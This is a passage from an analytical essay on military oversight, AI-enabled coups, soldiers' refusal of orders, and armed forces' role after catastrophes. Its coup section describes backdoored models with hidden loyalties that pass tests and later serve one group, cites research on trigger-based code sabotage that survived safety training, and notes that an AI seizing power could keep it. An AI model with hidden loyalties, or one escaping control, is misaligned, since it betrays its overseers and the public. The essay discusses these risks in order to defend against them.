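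The staff cuts allow a second test. The operational testing office lost half its staff on a known date and had to stop monitoring some programmes while it continued to monitor others. Researchers could compare how many serious faults in each group were found only after the equipment reached the troops. If the number rose for the programmes that lost their testers and stayed level for the rest, the testers had been preventing harm. If it didn't change for either group, Hegseth's claim that the testers duplicated other people's work would be much more plausible. The comparison would have to account for how officials chose which programmes to drop, since they probably dropped the ones that seemed safest.

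The memo on counter-drone weapons might produce the best evidence of all, because anyone who turns down a request must now sign an explanation and send it to one office. That office will soon have a file of signed, dated objections with reasons, and will know which ones senior officials overruled. In a few years, an inspector general could check how often systems approved over an objection failed in the way the objector had predicted, and whether another official with the same facts had approved something similar. If a few reviewers were right much more often than their colleagues, it would be worth finding out what they knew and giving them the harder cases.

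## Whether soldiers can check a seizure of power, and what automation changes

Officials wrote the rules on military AI for governments that intend to obey the law. But a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use armed force to take over the state. If that state had the world's most capable AI, its new rulers might be very hard to remove, and they could ruin many millions of lives. Until now, anyone attempting such a takeover has needed soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers have sometimes refused.

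### How a coup could do without people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. A plotter now needs troops to occupy buildings, police to make arrests, and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, warn the intended victims or work slowly, so a plotter who expects this has to win them over or give up. If machines could do the same jobs, a much smaller group could succeed, even in a democracy where the army would never support a coup.

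The simplest way to use automation to seize power is to build systems openly loyal to one person. A head of state might have military robots built to obey him above everyone else, and defend this as ordinary respect for the commander-in-chief. The armed forces wouldn't need to be fully automated, because a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

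A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves a particular person or group when the opportunity arises. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that something like this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on if it helped to build its successors or to write software for weapons.

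Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself. A company's leaders, or a few officials running a secret project, might have systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The group could start with no military equipment and take over other people's.

Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want no single person to control enough of it to stage a coup. They recommend that armed forces buy from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't affect all their AI systems. They want independent teams to search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop the project's own senior staff from tampering. They advise against a single national AI project unless another danger requires one. This conflicts with the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues,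 in which merging projects makes a disaster less likely.

A reader who commented on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust the AI to take power for him and could not easily use people to control it, so an AI with its own goals could keep the power it seized. This risk should deter careful people, but they seldom attempt coups anyway.

### Moscow, August 1991

The argument depends on soldiers having checked seizures of power in the past. The best-known case is the attempt by eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and announced on 19 August 1991 that they were in charge. Yazov sent several thousand troops and hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

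The troops went where he sent them. Resistance began when they met crowds around the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, was denouncing the coup. Major Sergei Yevdokimov, who commanded a tank battalion outside, agreed to use a few of his tanks to protect the building, though they reportedly had no shells.

The plotters planned to storm the building before dawn on 21 August. A KGB commando unit, Alpha, would break in after paratroopers and interior ministry troops had cleared a path through the crowd. Alpha's officers looked at the site, expected a massacre and refused to attack. General Boris Gromov kept the interior ministry's troops away, and General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, was already in contact with Yeltsin's side. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles in an underpass. In the morning Yazov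 ordered the army out of the city.

Much of this comes from officers who gave their accounts after the coup had failed, when having opposed it was an advantage. Grachev, for example, later became Russia's defence minister. It is hard to tell those who refused from those who waited to see who would win, and it isn't clear that anyone gave Alpha a final order to attack. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they try to join whichever side looks likely to win. On that view, the plotters' worst mistake was to leave Yeltsin free, which let him look like the likely winner.

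### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024 and ordered troops to shut down parliament (CNA, *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*). He lifted martial law about six hours later.

Special forces were to fly to the National Assembly by helicopter. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who ran operations at the command that defends the capital, later testified that he had repeatedly refused to let them into restricted airspace because nobody would tell him why they were flying. His superiors overruled him, but his refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes while lawmakers were still on their way. The soldiers then broke windows to get in, and parliamentary staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police, according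 to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). At about one in the morning, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law.

Kwak Jong-keun, the commander of the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and bring the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. Kwak did not order his men to do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said that he had received a similar order, had asked his commander to reconsider and had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river. Military lawyers objected to a plan to seize the election commission's computer servers, and some of the officers sent to take them spent the time in convenience stores instead.

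When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively. Hardly any of the soldiers and police disobeyed openly. They went where they were ordered and then did as little as they could.

The armed forces had complied more readily two months earlier, in October 2024, when they flew drones into North Korea. In December 2026 an appeals court confirmed that Yoon had meant the flights to provoke the North and give him a pretext for martial law. The court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 and shortened the terms of his defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Yoon's lawyers said that the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons full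 of rubbish that North Korea had sent south, and a drone operator could easily have believed this too. Yoon has also appealed against a life sentence for insurrection, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean ex-president Yoon appeals insurrection verdict* (2026).

### Seoul, 1979 and 1980

Forty-five years earlier, the same army had carried out a coup. On 12 December 1979 General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran military security, had the army's chief of staff arrested without the president's approval. The commander of the special forces opposed Chun, and some of his own paratroopers stormed his headquarters, wounded him and killed the aide who tried to defend him. The following May, Chun extended martial law to the whole country and sent paratroopers to Gwangju, where people were protesting against it. Soldiers beat, bayoneted and shot protesters, and killed more than 160 civilians by the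 official count.

A few officers had the conscience to resist in 1979, but Chun had a network of loyal officers in the right commands and moved faster than his opponents. By 2024, Korean officers knew that courts had eventually convicted Chun and that Gwangju had become a national disgrace. That knowledge probably did more to restrain the troops at the Assembly than anything in their orders.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. *AI-Enabled Coups* is right that plotters need cooperation, but they have often been able to get it. This need is therefore an unreliable safeguard, though removing it through automation would still be a serious loss where it has worked.

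### What machines would do differently

The soldiers in Moscow and Seoul mostly resisted by being slow, confused or unwilling to hurt people standing in front of them. A machine that carries out its orders efficiently wouldn't resist in any of these ways. Even one that refuses illegal orders might have flown the troops to the Assembly, because a flight to a public building isn't a crime. The colonel's objection rested instead on a rule against letting aircraft in without knowing their purpose. Software could apply a rule like that more firmly than he did, provided that headquarters couldn't switch it off.

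Machines may also all fail to refuse at the same time. Suppose a plot needs five units, and each has an 80% chance of cooperating (an illustrative figure). If the units are human and decide independently, the chance that all five cooperate is 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). If one AI model runs all five and every copy behaves alike, the chance is 80%. But if engineers can make that model refuse 99% of the time, the chance falls to 1%, much lower than with human soldiers.

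The comparison oversimplifies both soldiers and models. Soldiers watch each other and tend to act together, and copies of a model don't always behave alike. In the Hugging Face incident, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. Still, the calculation shows why it matters so much who decides what the model will refuse.

### The American duty to refuse

An American service member who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful order faces up to five years in prison in peacetime. Military courts start by inferring that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who refuses one risks being wrong about its legality. The inference doesn't apply to a plainly illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

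A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can defend herself by saying that she was following orders, unless she knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley failed with this defence after his men killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. When an order is merely doubtful, though, obeying is legally much safer than refusing.

Many of the orders a plotter needs would be of doubtful legality at worst, not clearly illegal. In June 2025 President Trump took command of 4,000 California National Guard soldiers and sent them to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes. A judge blocked the deployment, but an appeals panel let it go ahead. *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the same panel ruled by two votes to one that the order had exceeded the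 president's powers and was unconstitutional. The judges took 16 months to decide and still disagreed, so a junior soldier could hardly have settled the question on the way to the deployment.

In April 2026 the Seoul High Court described the duty of officials more broadly, holding that they need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The court was discussing presidential aides, not soldiers. An army would have trouble fighting even a just war if every soldier could refuse orders they considered unjust.

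### The lawmakers' video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders, without naming any. At the time, the administration was sending the National Guard into cities run by Democrats and attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. KIOS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon action against Mark Kelly over illegal orders video* (2026) reports that President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Prosecutors tried to indict all six in February 2026, but a grand jury refused.

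Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he could act only against Senator Mark Kelly, because Kelly was the only one formally retired from the military and so still under the Pentagon's jurisdiction (Fox News, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*). In January Hegseth censured Kelly, a former Navy captain, for having "counseled disobedience", and began a review that could have cut his rank and pension. Kelly sued. His lawyers said the video restated the rule on "patently illegal" orders (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*). They also quoted a 2016 speech in which Hegseth himself said the military wouldn't follow unlawful orders from its commander-in-chief.

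On 12 February Judge Richard Leon stopped the proceedings. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he wrote that courts allow the Pentagon to limit what serving troops say but had never extended those limits to retired troops. The government appealed, arguing that the video had in fact encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. Cole (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* that two of the three appeal judges seemed unconvinced at the hearing on 7 May. One of them pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches the same rule. The injunction was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). No appeal ruling had appeared by early December.

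The senator stated the law accurately, but that wouldn't help a soldier recognise an illegal order. Soldiers would normally ask a military lawyer, and those lawyers are under pressure too. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025 and has since announced a review of the military legal system. Julie Roland, a former Navy pilot with a law degree and a fierce critic of the administration, argues in The Fulcrum's *The Military Needs You To Help Defend It* that this leaves ordinary troops to judge difficult constitutional questions in the middle of an operation. The objections at Korea's counterintelligence command show how useful military lawyers can be during an attempt to seize power, if they feel safe enough to speak.

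### Dissent and civilian control

One person who refuses to go along can help to stop an abuse. At My Lai, warrant officer Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they opened fire, and had the villagers flown to safety. His angry reports helped to end the killing. Few people now think he should have deferred to the officers on the ground.

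The case against dissent is that officers may get used to it. Peter Feaver, who studies relations between armies and governments, argues that elected civilians have "a right to be wrong". An officer who blocks a foolish but lawful policy substitutes her own judgement for the voters'. The next officer may block a policy that would have made the country safer, such as a treaty that cuts nuclear weapons. Officers who stage coups also tend to believe they are refusing an unlawful government. Chile's commanders said so in September 1973, when they overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. They could cite a resolution of the lower house that accused him of breaking the constitution.

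The two sides disagree most about cases like General Mark Milley's. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that two days after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Milley told officers in the Pentagon's command centre that he had to be involved in any nuclear launch. Milley chaired the Joint Chiefs, but a launch order doesn't need the chairman's approval. He told the Senate that he had only reminded people of the procedure. If so, he did his job well, but if he meant to stop an order he disliked, he claimed a veto he had no legal right to, however good his reasons were.

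In Moscow and Seoul, unlike in Milley's case, another civilian authority with a better legal claim openly opposed the order, so an officer who held back could say she was obeying the constitution. In Seoul, the troops at the Assembly left after the vote. An officer without such an authority does better to ask for the order in writing, get legal advice and insist on the normal approvals. Those steps delay an abuse without giving her a veto over policy. They won't stop a harmful order that is lawful, and it is hard to see how soldiers could claim the power to stop such orders without becoming a danger themselves.

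### Who could write the limits into a machine

For AI systems, defence staff can settle some of these questions years before a crisis, when they have time to consult a lawyer. Staff in several posts have a role in these decisions.

| Post | Limit the person could write or enforce | How a leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who drafts requirements | The system refuses listed orders, such as detaining lawmakers, and records every order it receives | Drop the requirement as a cause of delay |
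| Policy official revising Directive 3000.09 | Any use against people at home needs approval from a second authority | Sign a waiver or a new directive |
| Military lawyer | A list of plainly illegal orders for engineers to test against | Replace the lawyer |
| Programme manager | Several suppliers, with access to their training data | Merge the programmes |
| Tester | Trials that look for hidden loyalties and obedience to illegal orders | Cut the testing staff |
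| Security officer who controls software updates | No change to the model without two people from separate commands | Put loyal people in both posts |

The tester could base her orders on the night of 3 December 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law. She would tell a model to clear a flight with no stated purpose, then to close the roads around a parliament, cut the parliament's telephones and find 20 named politicians, and she would record the order at which it stopped complying. A model that objected only to the last order would have done little to hinder the attempt in Seoul.

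Commanders can reasonably object that a weapon that pauses to check whether an order is legal could get its own side killed, and that an enemy might learn to trigger its refusals. Applying the limits only at home would avoid most of this problem, since armies rarely have to fight a foreign enemy in their own capital. But American law allows a president to use troops at home in some emergencies without anyone else's consent. Pentagon staff can't remove that power with a directive, so Congress would have to impose any requirement for a second approval.

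Leaving the limits to the supplier alone isn't safe either. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised work, and a company that can make a model refuse orders could also make it loyal to a particular person or group. The armed forces therefore have good reason to want control over changes to the model. But the leader whom the refusals are meant to stop may want the same control, so at least one of the two people who approve each software update should not answer to him.

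## What armed forces can do once a catastrophe has begun

Armed forces could do much less to keep society running after a catastrophe than many people expect, according to a British officer and a colleague who compared that expectation with military doctrine in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Armed forces have lorries, engineers, doctors and practice at working in bad conditions, but the two concluded that troops couldn't repair even medium-scale infrastructure. They concluded that the main thing armed forces could offer was a large group of people used to solving practical problems.

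### What British troops may do at home

Military aid to the civil authorities is the British system for using troops in domestic emergencies. A government department or local body asks for help, a defence minister approves the request, and civilians stay in charge of the response. If lives are in immediate danger, the local commander can act first and report afterwards. Under the Ministry of Defence's *UK Operations* (2022), that commander may be a private soldier if nobody more senior is there.

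The forum post relied on the 2007 edition of this doctrine, which described military aid as a last resort. Forces News' *Operation Temperer* repeats that phrase, but it is out of date. In the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Operations* (2017), the vice chief of the defence staff wrote that defence must be ready to play an early role. Officials still have to rule out help from neighbouring areas, private companies and charities before they call in troops, so the practical change is smaller than the new wording suggests. But ministers can waive that condition in a catastrophe, so the rules probably wouldn't stop the army from helping.

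The small number of personnel is a bigger problem. The post's estimate that the British armed forces have roughly 130,000 to 190,000 people, depending on whether one counts those in training, is still about right. The total on 1 July 2026 was 182,980, including reservists, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026). The full-time trained strength in January was 126,440, according to the UK Defence Journal (2026). Even the larger figure is only about one person for every 380 in the country, or about 130 for a town of 50,000, if nobody was abroad, ill or guarding nuclear weapons. Only about 1,600 are on call, according to Allison, in *UK holds 1600 troops...*. The ministry doesn't usually keep troops or equipment specifically for domestic emergencies, so it mostly lends whatever it can spare.

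The post also repeated a claim from the 2007 doctrine that all the forces' engineers together could do no more than the civilian engineers of a medium-sized town. This claim is harder to check because the doctrine gave no figures. According to the current edition, Royal Engineers can survey damage, make maps, work under water and put up temporary bridges, but much of their equipment doesn't meet civilian safety standards.

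The clean-up in Salisbury shows how slow specialist work can be. After somebody poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer there with a nerve agent in March 2018, the armed forces initially sent 180 people. Although the amount of nerve agent was small, military and defence specialists needed 356 days to clean 12 sites in and around the small city. They took 7,200 samples and spent more than 13,000 hours in protective suits.

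### Planners and improvisers

The remaining tasks are mostly planning, coordination, communications and transport. According to the forum post, British doctrine on overseas disaster relief has a similar emphasis, with far more about managing other people's efforts than about heavy engineering.

During the COVID pandemic in 2020, most British government departments were preparing for a narrow set of problems, such as hospital capacity or testing. Military analysts considered these alongside other dangers, including bad weather, and worked out how several simultaneous emergencies might strain the country. They also compared infection data with local reports to predict which outbreaks would grow, and headquarters sent testing teams where they were needed. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence, which is describing its own success and doesn't say how many predictions were wrong.

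Hospitals also needed more oxygen that spring, just as tanker drivers were expected to fall ill. The armed forces already had drivers trained to deliver fuel in a crisis, so officers worked with the two largest oxygen suppliers to retrain some of these drivers. The soldiers supplied hospitals for 39 days. Meanwhile, their headquarters helped the industry find qualified civilian drivers whose usual work had stopped. This may have been the more valuable contribution, since there were many more civilian drivers than soldiers.

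The military share of most jobs was small. A special vaccination force helped give about 64,800 injections in four months, while the whole country gave tens of millions. The officer admitted in his forum post that, as a military man, he rather liked the idea of communities depending on military problem-solvers. The oxygen deliveries partly support his view, but they relied on working lorries, roads and factories.

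### Ebola in Liberia

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed almost 10,400 people by March 2015, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Lead Inspector General for Operation United Assistance* (2015). More than 4,000 of them died in Liberia. On 16 September 2014 President Obama announced that he was sending troops there. Their main tasks, according to AFRICOM's *Logistics in support of Operation United Assistance*, were to set up laboratories, treatment units and a field hospital for infected health workers, and then to hand these over to the US Agency for International Development.

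| Part of the American effort in Liberia | Number |
|---|---|
| Troops sent | Nearly 3,000 |
| Treatment units the military built | 10 or 11 |
| Ebola patients treated in those units | 28 |
| Units that never had a patient | 9 |
| Health workers treated in the separate field hospital | 42, of whom 18 had Ebola |
| Liberian medical staff trained | 1,539 |
| Samples tested for Ebola | 4,709 |
| Items of protective equipment sent | 1.4 million |

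The troop and patient numbers come from Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* (2015), which drew on The New York Times. The military's own account, DVIDS's *U.S. Added Speed, Scale to West Africa Ebola Fight*, credits defence personnel with ten of the 15 units the United States helped to build. The last four rows come from The National Interest's *Lessons Forgotten*. Civilians did part of the work described in those rows.

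The Pulitzer Center reported that soldiers didn't treat the sick, move bodies or enforce quarantines. Officers of the US Public Health Service, who wear uniforms but aren't part of the armed forces, staffed the field hospital. The DoD Inspector General (2015) later found that the Pentagon's policies on moving and treating highly contagious patients didn't match the equipment and facilities it had created for the mission.

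The American-built Ebola units treated only about one patient for every 100 soldiers deployed, so their direct medical effect was tiny, mainly because of timing. New cases were already falling sharply when the first unit opened in November, and builders finished the last two only in January (Little, 2015, *Team eyes mission's next phase as Ebola treatment wraps in Liberia*). An academic study quoted in The National Interest credits Liberians' own measures with turning the epidemic round before the troops arrived.

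The treatment units that troops were sent to build were a reasonable precaution, even though beds stayed empty. In September 2014 the CDC, the American public health agency, estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January if nothing changed. But the units would have come late for that disaster too. If cases double every three weeks, they grow about sixfold during an eight-week wait between the president's announcement and the opening of the first unit.

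The training, laboratory tests and protective equipment reached far more people than the wards did. The American help may also have mattered by raising confidence. A nurse is more likely to keep working if she knows that a good hospital will treat her. One resident told the Pulitzer Center that he or she wanted American soldiers to patrol one of Monrovia's poorest districts. A Liberian official said that the help "came too late" but had left the country better able to keep the disease down. Staff attendance records from hospitals before and after the announcement would show whether it kept nurses at work.

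*US military ends Ebola mission in Liberia* (Bangor Daily News, 2015) reports that the mission ended in February 2015, well short of the nine to 12 months its commander had expected.

### Operation Warp Speed

Military staff played a more useful part in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID vaccines. The health and defence departments started it in May 2020 and aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, according to the official fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who had spent much of his Army career in logistics, was chief operating officer.

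Companies developed and made the vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that the companies saved time by overlapping trial stages and starting large-scale production early. The government took on much of the financial risk of making millions of doses of a vaccine that might then fail. Civilian agencies helped fund and run trials, judged whether the vaccines were safe and effective, and advised on who should get them first. Private carriers made most of the deliveries, and health workers and pharmacists gave the injections.

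Military staff helped connect these organisations. Army contracting officers bought doses, and a team based at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta worked with regional coordinators on distribution. Officials used the government's legal powers to make suppliers put vaccine orders first. When two factories couldn't hire enough quality control staff, the programme asked for 16 defence personnel to fill in. Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production* also mentions this arrangement. In U.S. Medicine's *DoD, CDC Tackle the Logistical Challenge of a Generation*, Perna described the aim as helping existing systems expand quickly.

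Americans outside the trials began getting the vaccine on 14 December 2020, and companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January. It is hard to say how much the military contributed to this speed. Pfizer, which made the first vaccine, had accepted a large advance order but no American money for development. The Pentagon had funded RNA vaccines earlier, but as a separate effort.

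The logisticians also made mistakes. That December, several states received fewer doses than they had expected, and Perna publicly took the blame. He had counted doses that hadn't finished the checks required before release. He knew a lot about moving supplies, but vaccines were new to him, and a civilian with years of experience in vaccine distribution might have caught the error.

Still, the programme used soldiers more sensibly than the Liberian mission did. Most of them did work for which companies or health agencies lacked staff, and nobody had to wait for them to build a parallel health service.

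### When no outside economy can help

Both operations depended on economies that still worked. The troops in Liberia got their supplies from abroad, and Operation Warp Speed could use factories, aircraft and pharmacies. Britain's standby battalions, the Army's first choice for general emergency work, can sustain themselves for 48 hours. Larger forces can last longer, but they need food, fuel and spare parts that civilians produce. A nuclear war might also destroy many bases.

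Food would be the main problem in a nuclear winter. If 70 million people in Britain each needed half a kilogram of grain a day, which provides roughly 1,700 calories, the country would need 35,000 tonnes a day. Delivering that would take 3,500 lorries, each carrying ten tonnes and making one delivery a day. The armed forces could perhaps provide a good share of the lorries, as long as they had fuel, but they could not produce the nearly 13 million tonnes of grain the country would need each year.

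Britain normally harvests about 20 million tonnes of cereals and feeds much of it to animals. If smoke destroyed most of the next harvest, the most important decision would be how quickly to stop feeding grain to livestock and start rationing it. Farm and food officials know most about that, and ministers would have to decide. Military planners could help them prepare by working out where the grain is, which roads and ports might still be open, and how to pass on orders over the Army's own radios if the telephones failed.

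A much worse pandemic would leave factories and roads intact, but people might be too ill or frightened to go to work. The Office for National Statistics counted about 10.6 million key workers in Britain in 2019, in jobs such as health care, food and utilities. If 5% of them stayed at home, the entire armed forces could replace only about a third of those missing, even if everyone in them had the right skills.

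Soldiers would also fall ill. In the spring of 2020, COVID infected more than 1,200 of the roughly 4,800 people on the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and put the ship out of action for weeks. A deadlier virus could do the same to a barracks. It would therefore make sense to give small teams protective equipment and train them in advance for a few essential jobs that are hard to fill, such as running a water treatment works. The oxygen deliveries went well partly because the drivers already knew how to drive a tanker.

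These conclusions apply best to Britain, whose forces are small and designed mainly to fight abroad. The American National Guard has more than 400,000 members spread across the country and regularly does disaster relief. Some other armies run farms and construction companies. These forces could do more than Britain's at first, but they too would run short of fuel and parts.

### Whether troops would crowd out civilians or threaten them

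Relying on soldiers can weaken the civilian services they are meant to help. Many military doctors and nurses already work in NHS hospitals, so sending them to an emergency may just move a shortage from one hospital to another. The British doctrine therefore requires planners to consult the health service first. Calling up reservists may also take them away from essential civilian jobs.

Relying on military help can weaken civilian agencies even after an emergency ends. When the American health department took over the Pentagon's vaccine work, it hadn't dealt with the loss of defence staff with specialised skills, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). A health ministry that expects to borrow soldiers also has less reason to train its own people. Charging for military help discourages this. Under the 2022 doctrine, civilian departments paid the full cost by default but nothing when lives were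 at risk, so they had the least financial reason to prepare for the worst emergencies. The defence ministry has since marked those charging rules as out of date.

There is a good argument for borrowing military drivers and planners for a few weeks, because soldiers are already trained and paid, and it would be wasteful to keep thousands of civilians waiting for a disaster that may never come. The argument is much weaker for laboratory staff and vaccine specialists, because a country needs them in ordinary years too.

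Critics also fear that a government will use troops to coerce people. In August 2014, before the Americans arrived, Liberian soldiers sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia, to contain Ebola. They opened fire during clashes with residents, and a 15-year-old boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. The episode gave sick people a reason to hide from the authorities, even though it wasn't a seizure of power.

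But most emergency work requires no force, as the American deployment showed, and the law can keep it that way. British soldiers have only an ordinary citizen's powers of arrest. Ministers could give them wider powers through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them.

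Those limits may fail in the worst cases. Hungry people may try to seize a grain store, and if nobody guards it, the strongest group will probably take the food. Parliament may also be unable to meet, so planners could name in advance the civilians who would take over its role, starting with local councils. Soldiers guarding the store would then know from written orders who controls the food and when their own authority ends unless those civilians renew it.
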